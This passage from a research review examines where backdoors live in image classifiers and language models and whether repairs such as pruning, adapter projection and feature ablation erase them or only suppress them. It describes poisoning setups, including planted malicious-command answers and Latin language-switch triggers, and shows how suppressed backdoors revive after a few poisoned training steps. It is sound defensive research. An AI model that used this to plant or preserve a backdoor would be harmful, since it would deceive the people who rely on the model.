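The method missed nearly all the filters and smooth patterns when applied to pixels, but detected most of them when applied deeper in the network. So a scan of the wrong layer can miss a global trigger, as Abbasi and colleagues warn, even when another layer contains a compact signature of it. The deeper scan also raised false alarms in clean networks from 2.8% to 14.7%. Kiourti and colleagues did not test the warping attack.

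### A visible signature is not a location

Kiourti and colleagues also compared individual layers in 23 backdoored networks that classify German road signs.

| Activation layer | Triggered pictures caught | Clean pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2% | 39.1% |
| 5 | 95.0% | 23.7% |
| 8 | 92.1% | 37.9% |
| 12 | 98.9% | 16.0% |
| 15 | 90.6% | 31.4% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0% |

The detector isolated the trigger's effect in layer 12 but not in layer 20. If the network's layers run one after another, the effect must still pass through layer 20 to reach the output, so this result does not show that the backdoors are confined to layer 12. One possible reason the detector missed the effect in layer 20 is that, by this depth, a triggered picture looks much like an ordinary member of the target class. Abbasi and colleagues describe this similarity as typical of patch and blended triggers.

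The high scores in earlier layers are no better a guide to where the backdoor is stored, because a layer that the attack never changed can still carry a strong signature from the layer before it. Testing whether a layer's weights matter requires changing them.

The same problem arises in language models. Reese and colleagues trained linear probes on 40 backdoored language models whose triggers and planted answers were fixed phrases. After each layer, they computed the average activity separately for inputs that activated the backdoor and inputs that did not. The probe scored a new input by projecting its activity onto the difference between the two averages.

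The measure of success was the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random input that activates the backdoor scores higher than a random one that does not. Guessing gives 0.5. Across backdoors, the AUC of the best layer averaged 0.935, with a median of 0.993.

At first, the probes worked well even before the first layer, probably because they detected the last word of the trigger. To control for this, Reese and colleagues made a second set of clean inputs that also ended with that word. With these, the probes did no better than chance before the first layer, but improved quickly and usually levelled off after the fourth.

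Reese and colleagues suggest that most of the learned behaviour appears around layer 4. The probes support the narrower conclusion that the model has usually detected the trigger by then, and later layers may still be needed to produce the planted answer. As Reese and colleagues point out, a signal that enters the residual stream is unlikely to disappear, so a probe that succeeds at layer 25 may be detecting information that layer 4 added. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) also traces the representation of the French trigger in the Gaperon models to early layers.

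The readability of the backdoor also depended on where the attacker put the planted answer in the poisoned examples. The best probe had an average AUC of 0.998 when the answer came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere after the trigger. The learning rate and the share of poisoned data made little difference. Part of the AUC gap may come from the labels, because Reese and colleagues counted a backdoor as active only if the planted answer appeared within the next 50 tokens. A model trained to give the answer at an unpredictable point may have detected the trigger without giving the answer within that window.

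### Testing on networks with known infected neurons

To judge whether a method finds the right neurons, researchers need networks in which they already know the answer. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BDefects4NN*, built a database of 1,654 such image classifiers. They made them as follows:

1. Start with a clean network and rank the neurons in each layer by how much they contribute to its predictions on pictures of the target class.
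2. Choose a group of neurons from every layer except the last. The smallest groups have one or two neurons per layer, and the others have 5%, 10% or 20% of each layer.
3. Plant a backdoor in the group. For three of the four attacks, this means training only these neurons and the final classifier on poisoned data. The fourth trains a separate small network and puts it in their place.
4. Set the group's outputs to zero, and keep the network in the database only if this lowers the attack success rate (ASR) by more than 50 points.

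In the retained networks, zeroing the infected neurons lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 89 points on average and clean accuracy by 10. But the infected neurons were not enough to sustain the backdoor on their own. For the three poisoning attacks on road signs, zeroing all the other neurons lowered ASR by 71 points on average.

Xiao and colleagues compared six ways of finding the infected neurons. Their measure of overlap gives more credit for finding neurons that contribute more to the backdoor:

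overlap = (share of the backdoor contribution in the neurons found) × (number infected) / (number infected or flagged)

For example, suppose 10 neurons are infected and a method flags 10, of which 5 are correct. If those 5 account for 70% of the contribution, the overlap is 0.7 × 10 / 15, or 47%. The six methods averaged 17.64% on CIFAR-10. If all infected neurons contributed equally, a method that flagged the right number would get that score by finding about three in ten of them.

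The table shows averages over four architectures and the four group sizes on CIFAR-10. A negative fall in accuracy is a gain.

| Method | Neurons it flags | Overlap | Fall in ASR / accuracy after pruning (points) | Fall in ASR / accuracy after fine-tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | Those whose weights can most amplify small changes | 41.8% | 65 / 29 | 90 / −1 |
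| Adversarial neuron pruning | Those most sensitive to disturbed weights | 36.1% | 85 / 16 | 86 / −1 |
| SLICER | Those that contribute least on clean pictures | 12.5% | 33 / 14 | 33 / −1 |
| deepmufl | Those that look suspicious in tests on altered copies of the network | 7.2% | 28 / 30 | 35 / 15 |
| Neural Cleanse | Those that respond most to a reconstructed trigger | 6.0% | 22 / 1 | 4 / 29 |
| Fine-pruning | Those least active on clean pictures | 2.3% | 4 / 2 | 2 / 22 |
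| Perfect localisation | The infected neurons | 100% | 91 / 21 | 93 / −1 |

Across the six methods, pruning lowered ASR by 39.5 points and accuracy by 15.3, while fine-tuning lowered ASR by 41.5 and accuracy by 10.5. Fine-pruning and Neural Cleanse could not have scored well on overlap, because they searched only the layer before the classifier, while the infected neurons were in every layer but the last. Xiao and colleagues supplied the other four methods with the number of infected neurons in each layer, which a real defender would not know.

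Channel Lipschitz pruning, the best method, found small backdoors much more easily than large ones. Its average overlap was 82% for the smallest groups but only 19% for the largest. Adversarial neuron pruning stayed near 34% for both.

Finding the right neurons generally led to better repairs, as Xiao and colleagues conclude, but a repair could work without an accurate list of them. For the largest groups, fine-tuning the neurons flagged by channel Lipschitz pruning lowered ASR by 83 points, despite their 19% overlap with the infected neurons. Fine-tuning exactly the infected neurons lowered it by 90 points.

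A backdoor that runs through every layer does not always need a repair in every layer. In VGG-13 networks with the smallest infected groups, pruning the neurons that Neural Cleanse flagged in a single layer lowered ASR by 85 points. The backdoor ran through so few neurons that cutting it in one layer was usually enough. Fine-tuning the same neurons lowered ASR by less than 2 points. Pruning worked much less well in the ResNets, where Neural Cleanse also found fewer of the infected neurons.

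The database also shows why failure to find a backdoor is poor evidence that it is widely spread. Xiao and colleagues planted a style-based trigger called DFST in VGG-13, again using 5% of the neurons in each layer. Channel Lipschitz pruning had an overlap of 3% for this attack, compared with 35% for the four main attacks. The infected groups were the same size, so the difference came from how well the method detected them.

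Xiao and colleagues tested only one language model, the six-billion-parameter ChatGLM. They planted a backdoor in a random 10% of the neurons in each attention layer. In the last attention layer, the neurons selected by fine-pruning's criterion had an overlap of only 0.26% with the backdoored ones, and pruning left the attack success rate at 99.6%. Fine-pruning was also the weakest method on image classifiers, so this test is a poor guide to what language-model methods can do.

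BDefects4NN, built by Xiao and colleagues, still appears to be the only large database with labels for individual neurons. The TrojAI collection, for example, has many backdoored models, but its attackers trained whole networks. Xiao and colleagues argue that this may let neurons throughout a network learn parts of the backdoor, because networks have spare capacity, and that there is therefore no reliable list of infected neurons to test against. If backdoors do spread this way, ordinary poisoning may produce backdoors that are more spread out than those in BDefects4NN. BDefects4NN cannot be used to test this, because Xiao and colleagues chose where to plant each backdoor and discarded networks in which zeroing those neurons had too little effect.

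### Location depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor

Some backdoors are confined to one layer or block, and others spread over nearly the whole network. In Lazarus, the attacker edits only one block. When Zhuang and colleagues backdoored a small, clean classifier by training it further, the backdoor was concentrated in one layer. The backdoors in BDefects4NN run through nearly every layer by design. The poisoning rate also matters. At low rates, Min and colleagues could not remove a backdoor by retraining only the final classifier. A defender who does not know how the attack was carried out therefore has no good reason to rule out any layer in advance.

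These studies also used different networks and triggers, so they do not isolate the effect of the planting method. A better experiment would use the same architecture, trigger and target class throughout, but plant the backdoor in different ways, such as poisoning the data from the start, training a finished network further, and editing weights directly. Each backdoored network would be paired with a clean one that has the same starting weights and, where there is training, the same order of examples.

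Researchers could then swap every combination of layers between the twins. Moving clean layers into the backdoored network would reveal the smallest set that disables the backdoor, and moving backdoored layers into the clean network would reveal the smallest set that installs it. ResNet-18 has eight main blocks, so swapping whole blocks would require only 256 combinations in each direction.

The experiment would need two controls. Swapping layers between two separately trained clean networks would show how much damage comes from mismatched layers, which could be severe if the networks were separate from the start of training. Swapping layers in networks with backdoors planted only in known layers would show whether the method can identify those layers.

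## Is the layer that attribution points to the best one to repair?

The part of a network that responds strongly to the trigger may not be the part where changing the weights would best stop the planted behaviour, though many repairs are based on the assumption that it is. Researchers who edit facts in language models had already found that where a network carries information can differ from where a change to the weights works best.

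### Tracing facts and editing them

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the inference on GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. They located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the model's input for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then copy clean activity back into a few neighbouring feed-forward blocks and measure how much of the lost probability returns:

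tracing effect = (P_restored − P_noised) / (P_clean − P_noised)

Next, they edited each fact at nine different layers using ROME, which makes a rank-one edit to a feed-forward matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should work better at layers with a larger tracing effect. Across 652 facts, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

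These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. But the result also held for weaker editing methods and for other goals. One goal, erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer, resembles backdoor removal. Across all combinations of method and goal, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

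Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers have added. Suppose layers 5 to 8 each add 1 to the residual stream in the direction of "Seattle", and layer 12 adds nothing. Tracing would attribute none of the fact to layer 12, yet an edit that makes layer 12 subtract 4 would cancel what layers 5 to 8 added.

The same arithmetic applies to a backdoor, so a defender should not assume that the highest-scoring layer is the best one to edit. The choice of layer still mattered a great deal in the study, and tracing can still be useful. ROME's default layer came from tracing results averaged over many facts, and it worked well. A defender who has the trigger can similarly average tracing results over the many inputs that one backdoor affects.

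Averaging matters because individual traces are unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes tracing the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three differently worded prompts, which put the peak at layers 16, 12 and 20. Even averages are only a rough guide. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that the best layers to edit overlapped with the traced ones but did not match them exactly, so they chose each model's layers by measuring edits directly.

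Output-based tracing may also point to the wrong stage of a computation. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) distinguished the feed-forward layers that look up a fact from the later parts that turn it into an answer. When they fine-tuned only the parts that output-based tracing had selected, the edits often did no better than edits to the whole model. Edits to the lookup layers held up better when they tested the same fact with a multiple-choice question.

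Finding the right weights can still help. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) trained language models on the personal details of invented people, split into six groups, and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Existing unlearning methods suppressed the details in the models' answers but were very imprecise about which weights they changed. Given the correct locations, even a simple gradient method removed the details well. Ordinary training doesn't confine information this neatly, so knowing the locations may help less in practice.

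### Triggers that use the model's own language heads

Three 2026 studies trace a backdoor in the Gaperon models from the trigger to the output. The trigger, a three-word Latin phrase, makes the models continue English text in French or German.

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* used activation patching in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters to rank attention heads in two ways. To find trigger heads, the researchers gave the model an English text followed by a fake Latin phrase, then replaced one head's output with its average under the real trigger. They measured how much more likely this made the first token of a French or German continuation. To find language heads, they used no trigger and replaced the head's output on an English text with its average on texts in the target language.

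They compared the ten highest-ranking heads on each list using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap score is 0 when two lists share nothing and 1 when they are identical. Scores ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, while random lists would average less than 0.01. With ten heads per list, 0.18 means three shared heads out of 17 distinct ones, and 0.43 means six out of 14. The triggers therefore work partly through heads that the model already uses to choose its output language, and removing those heads could damage ordinary French or German.

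But high-ranking heads were not always necessary. When the researchers ablated the heads that appeared on both lists, the model's predictions of German became clearly worse than when they ablated random heads. In the two larger models, predictions of French did not become clearly worse, with or without the trigger. A defender who removed the top-ranked heads would therefore probably have left the French backdoor working. The researchers suggest that French is a default for these models because they saw so much of it in training.

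### From early heads to the last block

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8B model, whose layers they number from 0 to 31. They found three stages:

1. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last token. No head contributes more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together contribute 20% to 25%.
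2. The residual stream carries the signal through layers 8 to 30.
3. The feed-forward block in layer 31 turns the signal into high scores for French words. Restoring this block's activity alone recovers about 62% of the trigger's effect.

A defender who ranked single components would choose the last feed-forward block. But that block handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way, so weakening it could also harm the model's French. The attention in layer 17 had the second-highest score, 22%, but setting that attention to zero did not reduce the trigger's effect enough to confirm a clear role.

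The middle layers present the opposite problem, because probes can miss a signal that is there. Probes trained to tell French from English classified the triggered text as English through most of the middle and later layers. Yet when Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the last token's activity at any single layer, they removed about 95% or more of the trigger's effect. A defender looking for signs of French would have dismissed layers where an intervention works. This intervention is too crude for a repair, though, because it can also make the model produce nonsense.

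The scores also depend on how researchers disrupt the trigger. When they used random noise, restoring the last token's activity at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect. When they replaced the trigger with common English words, the same restoration recovered 47%. The noise had probably damaged the trigger's other tokens so badly that later heads could not use them. From layer 7 onwards, the scores from the two methods were within about three points of each other.

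### Parts that detect and parts that control

Corrupting everything at one position removes the trigger's signal along with much else. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for smaller targets using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ hⱼdⱼ

Each direction dⱼ is called a feature, hⱼ is its strength on the current token, and b is a constant. Training keeps most strengths at zero. The autoencoders for the 8B model had 32,768 or 131,072 features, and some were trained to use only about one feature per token. Ideally, each feature stands for something recognisable, such as the trigger or French text.

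The researchers measured three things for each trigger:

- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, shows how well a feature separates triggered prompts from translation requests and ordinary text. If a feature is active on every triggered prompt but half of its activity is on other text, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67.
- The ablation drop is the fall in the share of triggered prompts that the model continues in the target language when up to ten selected features are set to zero.
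- The steering rate is the share of prompts without the trigger that the model continues in the target language when the researchers add one feature's direction.

In the study, a detector is a feature with a high F1, and a causal handle must pass at least one of the other two tests. The table shows results for the 8B model at layers 15 and 26. Each figure is the best from the study's main type of autoencoder, JumpReLU, trained on text with extra triggered examples, so figures in the same row can come from different autoencoders.

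| Trigger | Layer | F1 | Ablation drop | Steering rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 15 | 1.00 | 79 points | 89% |
| French | 26 | 0.87 | 6 points | 28% |
| German | 15 | 1.00 | 92 points | 0% |
| German | 26 | 0.74 | 73 points | 1% |

At layer 26, these autoencoders detected the French trigger with a higher F1 score than the German one, but ablation suppressed only the German trigger, so a defender who chose between those features by F1 would have picked the wrong one to ablate.

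The German results are weak only for steering. German made up less than 1% of the training text, and Antoun and colleagues suggest that one direction is not enough to make the model write German without the trigger. Repair only has to stop the planted behaviour, so the ablation drop is the more relevant test. By that measure, the German features at layer 15 were the best target in the table.

The split was clearest within layer 15. Autoencoders trained on the outputs of the attention heads and the feed-forward block and on the residual stream all found features with an F1 of 1.00, but nearly all the control came from the residual stream. In the attention and feed-forward outputs, ablation never lowered the rate of French by more than 2 points or the rate of German by more than 4, and steering never raised the rate of French above 2%.

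Even in the residual stream, the results varied between autoencoders. Two had French detectors with almost identical F1 scores (0.999 and 0.998) but steering rates of 89% and 4%. In the first autoencoder, ablation cut the share of triggered prompts continued in French from 82% to 3%. The researchers scored only the language of the continuations, so the figures don't show whether the model still wrote good English or could still write French on request.

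Attribution did no better than F1 in the last layer. Antoun and colleagues scored each feature by its activity times the gradient of the difference between French and English scores. Two features at layer 31 ranked in the top 20 on 92% of triggered prompts, and a third on 68%. Steering with any of them produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating all three raised the share of French continuations from 71% to 77%. By this layer the switch to French has already happened, and these features mostly reflect it. Across all layers of the 1B and 8B models, 81% of the candidate features for French met the paper's standard for high attribution, too many for attribution to single out good targets.

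A defender who doesn't know the trigger faces a further difficulty. Autoencoders trained on text with no triggered examples still had some features at layer 15 that could switch the model to French 91% of the time or to German 93%. But these features controlled language in general. Passing the model's activity through the autoencoders, before removing any feature, cut triggered French to 16% and triggered German to 0%, so the ablation test could not show whether the features carried the trigger's effect.

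The gap between detection and control also appears outside backdoors. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) found that features steered Gemma 2 models well when chosen for their effect on the output, but poorly when chosen for what activates them. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) tested four models on questions about invented people and things. One Gemma model's internal activity perfectly separated real ones from invented ones, but the model still made up answers about the invented ones most of the time. In all four models, the direction that detected an invention was almost perpendicular to the one that controlled the response.

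These studies provide strong evidence against using detection alone to choose which layer to repair. The evidence for where to intervene is narrower, since all three Gaperon studies concern harmless language switches in one family of models. A backdoor that inserts malicious code, for example, might depend on different layers.

### Attribution built around the edit

One reply to Hase and colleagues is that tracing fails because it doesn't account for the edit. Yang and colleagues' layer score does account for the planned rank-one edit, so it addresses the defender's question of which layer to repair much more directly than a measure of how strongly each layer responds to the trigger.

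The layer ranked first by the score was the best one to edit in nine of the twelve image classifiers, and the best layer ranked in the top three in eleven. In the remaining network, a ResNet-34 with 16 candidate layers, the best layer ranked in the top five.

This supports using the score to shortlist layers. But the score has limits that a larger test would not remove. It predicts the effect of a very small edit, but the actual edit may be large. It doesn't estimate the harm to performance on ordinary inputs, which the method checks only after editing. Because it assumes a rank-one edit, it may rank layers wrongly for a defender who plans to prune or fine-tune them.

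### Testing a layer before changing it permanently

Attribution can save time by reducing hundreds of candidate layers to a few, but the defender should confirm each one by intervention before making a permanent change. This means trying the planned repair on a copy of the network, one candidate at a time, and measuring both attack success rate (ASR) and ordinary performance on inputs that were not used in the selection. The choice of performance metric also matters because it can change which layer is best. In one case, switching metrics moved the best layer from 20 to 11.

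The trial should also include randomly chosen locations of the same size, as Wang and Veitch (2025) show in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in the language model Alpaca-7B for their ability to separate true answers from false ones. Adding a simple vector to those heads' outputs made the model more truthful, while doing so to random heads had little effect. This looked like good evidence that the probes had found the right heads.

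The advantage largely disappeared when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best change for each set of heads. Random sets of 16 then often did as well as the chosen set, and about as well as training that wasn't restricted to particular heads. They also tried 24 single heads, and five matched the full result, although none of the five had scored well with the probes. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the behaviour was located in the edited heads.

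Several layers may be suitable, so a defender can choose the one whose repair does the least damage. The trial should use the same kind of change as the final repair, because the heads ranked differently under the simple vector and the trained change. If random locations do as well as the shortlist, attribution has not helped the defender choose where to make the repair.

If no single change works, the defender should try groups of candidates, since one part can compensate for the loss of another. A defender without the trigger cannot measure the real attack success rate and has to test with a reconstructed or planted trigger. This check is weaker because planting a second backdoor can move the first onto a different pathway, as the ablations of Locphylax models suggest.

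## Is the backdoor erased or only suppressed?

An attack success rate (ASR) of zero means that no tested input with the trigger produced the attacker's answer, but it doesn't show how close those inputs came. In the airplane example, suppose the patch raises a frog picture's "airplane" score from 1 to 12, while its "frog" score is 6. If a repair cuts the patched picture's airplane score to 5, the network answers "frog" and the attack fails. But the patch still adds 4 points to the airplane score, when it would add almost nothing in a network that never had a backdoor. A little more training, or a slightly different patch, could close the remaining 1-point gap.

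### Early evidence from image classifiers

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) shows that feature shift tuning, an earlier method from the same lead researchers, leaves such a remnant. The researchers briefly retrained repaired classifiers on a small dataset that included a few poisoned pictures. Average ASR rose back to about 82% in classifiers repaired by adversarial neuron pruning and about 85% in those repaired by feature shift tuning. Under the same retraining, ASR stayed low in clean classifiers and in backdoored ones that had been repaired using the real trigger with correct labels. For a ResNet-18 repaired with the real trigger, retraining raised ASR only from 1.3% to 2.2%.

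To explain the difference, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired network with those of the backdoored one:

W(t) = (1 − t) · W_backdoored + t · W_repaired

For most repair methods, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of a mix with the repaired weights. After repair with the real trigger, ASR stayed low until the backdoored weights made up over 80% of the mix. The other repairs had stopped too close to the backdoored weights.

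One remedy, path-aware minimization, uses reconstructed triggers and computes each training step at a point slightly nearer to the backdoored weights, so the repair has to work there too. On CIFAR-10, it cut ResNet-18's attack success rate (ASR) from 99.1% to 2.2%, and retraining raised it only to 4.6%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.9 points. On Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy fell by 4.9 points, and the ASR was 7.5% after retraining.

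The weakness remains. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) retrained classifiers that three leading methods had repaired, and ASR rose above 80% in most cases. They argue that a lasting repair needs training examples that closely match the backdoor's features while keeping the image's ordinary content. This would explain why the real trigger works so well.

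### Projecting a backdoor out of an adapter

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* asks the same question about language models. Fu and Gao trained LoRA adapters on 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones, in which a code comment after the request led to a malicious command. These adapters add βBA to a weight matrix, where A compresses the input to eight numbers, B expands them into an output, and β is a constant. Most tests used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with 168 adapted matrices in 24 layers.

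The repair removes one output direction from each B:

1. Run 12 instructions through the model, with and without each of six suffixes.
2. At each adapted matrix, record the difference that the suffix makes to the adapter's output, δ = BA(z_suffix − z_plain), where z is the average input to that matrix.
3. Find the direction u, of length 1, along which these 72 differences vary most.
4. Project u out of B.

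This took less than five seconds and reduced ASR, averaged over 20 suffixes, from 60.4% to 0%. The defender doesn't need the trigger, since polite suffixes such as "thank you" worked as well. They work because B stretches almost any difference towards its strongest output direction. The method failed on Spark-X2.6-4B, where the backdoor used all eight channels and ASR only fell from 17.5% to 16.2%. When the trigger was a sentence style built on double negatives, the polite suffixes left an ASR of 54.2%.

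Even where the repair brought ASR to zero, 58.3% of the trigger's effect on the adapter's output, measured by norm, remained. To test whether the remaining effect mattered, Fu and Gao merged each repaired adapter into the model, attached a new one, and trained it on five poisoned examples.

| Starting point | ASR before retraining | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, never backdoored | 0% | 0% | 100% |
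| One direction removed from B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| LoRA-Patch | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| One direction removed from each side of BA | 0% | 92–97% | 100% |
| Six directions removed from both A and B | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Same, with directions from a clean adapter added | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Clean adapter trained on 1,000 examples | 0% | 0% | 42% |

The remnant of the backdoor is visible only in the first pass, because by the second the base model has learned the backdoor from scratch. Average loss in the first pass was 0.40 for the model with one direction removed and 2.27 for the base model, so the repaired model learned the poisoned examples much more easily. By the third pass, every model in the table had an attack success rate of 100%.

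This makes the test more useful as a diagnostic than as a simulation of a likely attack. Someone who can slip five poisoned examples into later training can backdoor a clean model with one more pass. A larger worry for most users is that harmless training might revive a suppressed backdoor, which Fu and Gao do not report testing.

### Where the boundary lies

In each round, Fu and Gao removed one more direction from each side of the adapter to find out how much of the trigger's effect a repair has to remove.

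| Rounds | Trigger's effect remaining | ASR after one pass of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 100% |
| 2 | 36.6% | 100% |
| 3 | 28.4% | 75% |
| 4 | 22.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 16.9% | 8.3% |
| 6 | 12.4% | 0% |

They place the boundary near 20%. Above 25% the backdoor returned in most cases, and below 15% the repaired model had no head start over a clean one. The figures come from 12 test prompts, so 41.7% is five successes and 8.3% is one. The data fit a gradual decline as well as they fit a sharp boundary. The boundary may also vary between models. In InternLM2.5-1.8B, removing six directions from both sides still left an ASR of 100% after one pass.

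How quickly the backdoor returns depends on how much of the original link between trigger and answer survives, not simply on the size of the adapter's weight change. Adding random noise to the poisoned adapter more than doubled the size of its change, but the backdoor still returned in one pass. Randomly rotating the poisoned adapter's outputs kept the size the same but removed the head start.

However, removing six of an adapter's eight directions also removes most of what it learned legitimately. After this repair, the model's perplexity on benign answers (lower is better) was 24.1, compared with 24.6 with the adapter switched off and 6.1 with a clean adapter trained on 1,000 examples. Adding directions from a clean adapter lowered perplexity to 6.5 and made the model about as resistant to retraining as the clean adapter did. In a larger test, the attack success rate for this combination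 was 43% after two passes. But a defender who already has a good clean adapter for the task could use that instead.

Fu and Gao also report that NEEDLE left an ASR of 58.3% before retraining and 100% after one pass. However, the version they describe leaves part of the backdoor direction in place whenever it overlaps with the protected directions. NEEDLE itself removes all output along the backdoor direction, so these results are weak evidence about how it performs.

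Some evidence suggests that OrthoPurify erases more of the backdoor than pruning does. Yang and colleagues retrained repaired LLaVA models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Models repaired by pruning regained a high ASR with as few as 50 examples, while ASR rose much more slowly after OrthoPurify. The experiment did not include a model that had never had a backdoor, so it does not show whether models repaired by OrthoPurify still relearn the backdoor faster than a clean model would.

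### Side effects of the projection

The effect of removing one direction on an adapter's ordinary task depended on how closely that task was tied to the trigger. On a standard poisoned adapter, the share of answers in the required three-part format rose from 50.0% to 91.7%, above the base model's 83.3%. In another adapter, every ordinary answer began with a fixed header, which the backdoor replaced with its own. The header and the trigger relied on much the same direction, so removing it reduced the share of ordinary answers with the correct header from 100% to 86%. The share after fine-pruning was 94%, but with 50 prompts the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

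The projection also damaged clean adapters. Fu and Gao trained one to give short replies, which averaged 56 characters. The projection raised the average to 119, about three-quarters of the way back to the base model's 141. Polite suffixes pick out an adapter's strongest direction whether or not the adapter has a backdoor, so the method can remove a legitimate skill just as easily. Fu and Gao therefore advise screening adapters for signs of a backdoor before applying the projection.

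### Other inputs that reach the same backdoor

A suppressed backdoor might also respond to triggers other than the original one. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026; not the review of defences with the same first author) argues that this is to be expected. A network compresses thousands of pixel values into a few hundred features, so many different pictures produce nearly the same features. Poisoned training teaches the network to shift the features of triggered pictures in a particular direction, d, which the paper estimates from the difference between average features with and without the trigger. If a shift along d raises the final classifier's score for the target class, any change to a picture that causes this shift should activate the backdoor, even if it looks nothing like the original trigger. Retraining on the original trigger may stop that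 trigger from causing the shift but leave the classifier's response to d unchanged.

To check the direction d, they added it to the features of clean pictures. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% at 60% of the shift the trigger usually causes, and to nearly 100% at the full shift. They then searched for small changes to each picture that raised the target's score and moved the picture's features along d. The table shows how often these alternative triggers worked on repaired CIFAR-10 classifiers. BAN fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD trains it to imitate a clean network's internal activity.

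| Original attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warping | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Different trigger for each picture | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

These results are less conclusive than they look, because Abad and colleagues did not run the same search on clean networks. Small optimised changes to an image can fool almost any classifier, with or without a backdoor. Alignment with d is not conclusive either. Because d raises the target class's score, any change that pushes an image towards that class will tend to align with d.

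Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, did include clean networks when they adjusted original triggers to work on repaired ones. With full access to the network, the adjusted triggers succeeded 79.3% of the time on repaired networks and 61.7% on clean ones. The gap was 9 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 31 points on Tiny ImageNet. Repaired networks are therefore more vulnerable than clean ones, but most of the raw success rate does not come from a leftover backdoor. The retraining experiments are stronger evidence of a leftover backdoor because clean networks resisted the same retraining.

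Abad and colleagues call for defences that remove the backdoor's region of feature space instead of a particular trigger, but they do not build one. They did train networks to correctly classify pictures containing alternative triggers. On CIFAR-10, a new search for alternative triggers after this training still succeeded at least 95% of the time for the patch, blended and warping attacks. They conclude that removing one alternative trigger leaves room for others. But the alternative triggers used in the training also still worked at least 95% of the time, so the simpler explanation is that the training failed.

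NEEDLE and OrthoPurify already target directions inside a model, and searching for alternative triggers would be a useful test of both. In language models, removing one backdoor can also weaken others, and Bouger and colleagues found that this transfer grew quickly as they put the trigger in a larger share of training samples.

### Layers that the repair leaves unchanged

A repair limited to a few layers leaves the attacker's weights in the other layers. Suppose one channel detects the attacker's patch, outputting 3 on patched pictures and 0 on the rest, and a weight in the next layer uses that output to raise the airplane score. A defender who sets this weight to zero stops the attack but leaves the detector working. If someone later trains the network on a patched frog labelled "airplane", the gradient for the zeroed weight is the error signal times the channel's output of 3, so the first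 training step starts to restore the link. If the defender had removed the detector instead, its output would be 0, and the network would have to learn to recognise the patch again.

Fu and Gao measured this effect when they continued training a repaired adapter without merging it. The repair had changed only B, so A still responded to the trigger. In all 168 matrices, the gradient at the first training step had a component along the removed direction. On average, this component accounted for 31 times as much of the gradient's squared norm as a component along a random direction would.

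Fu and Gao also compared edits to different layers. Removing one direction from each matrix in layers 16 to 23 alone brought ASR to 0%, the same as editing all 24 layers. Editing only layers 0 to 7 this way raised ASR from 60.4% to 68.8%. When they limited each edit to the same total size, ASR was 12.5% after editing the late layers, 19.6% after editing all layers, and 70.8% after editing the early layers. Judged by ASR, the late layers are the best ones to edit. But Fu and Gao did not retrain the model after the late-only edit, which leaves two-thirds of the adapter's layers as the attacker trained them. Since retraining restored the backdoor in one pass even after an edit to every layer, it would probably also restore it after the late-only edit.

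The 2024 work on image classifiers points the same way. Zhu and colleagues took the neurons in each layer that the trigger changed most and compared their activity on triggered pictures across networks:

coefficient = average over layers of [S(repaired, backdoored) − S(clean, backdoored)] / [1 − S(clean, backdoored)]

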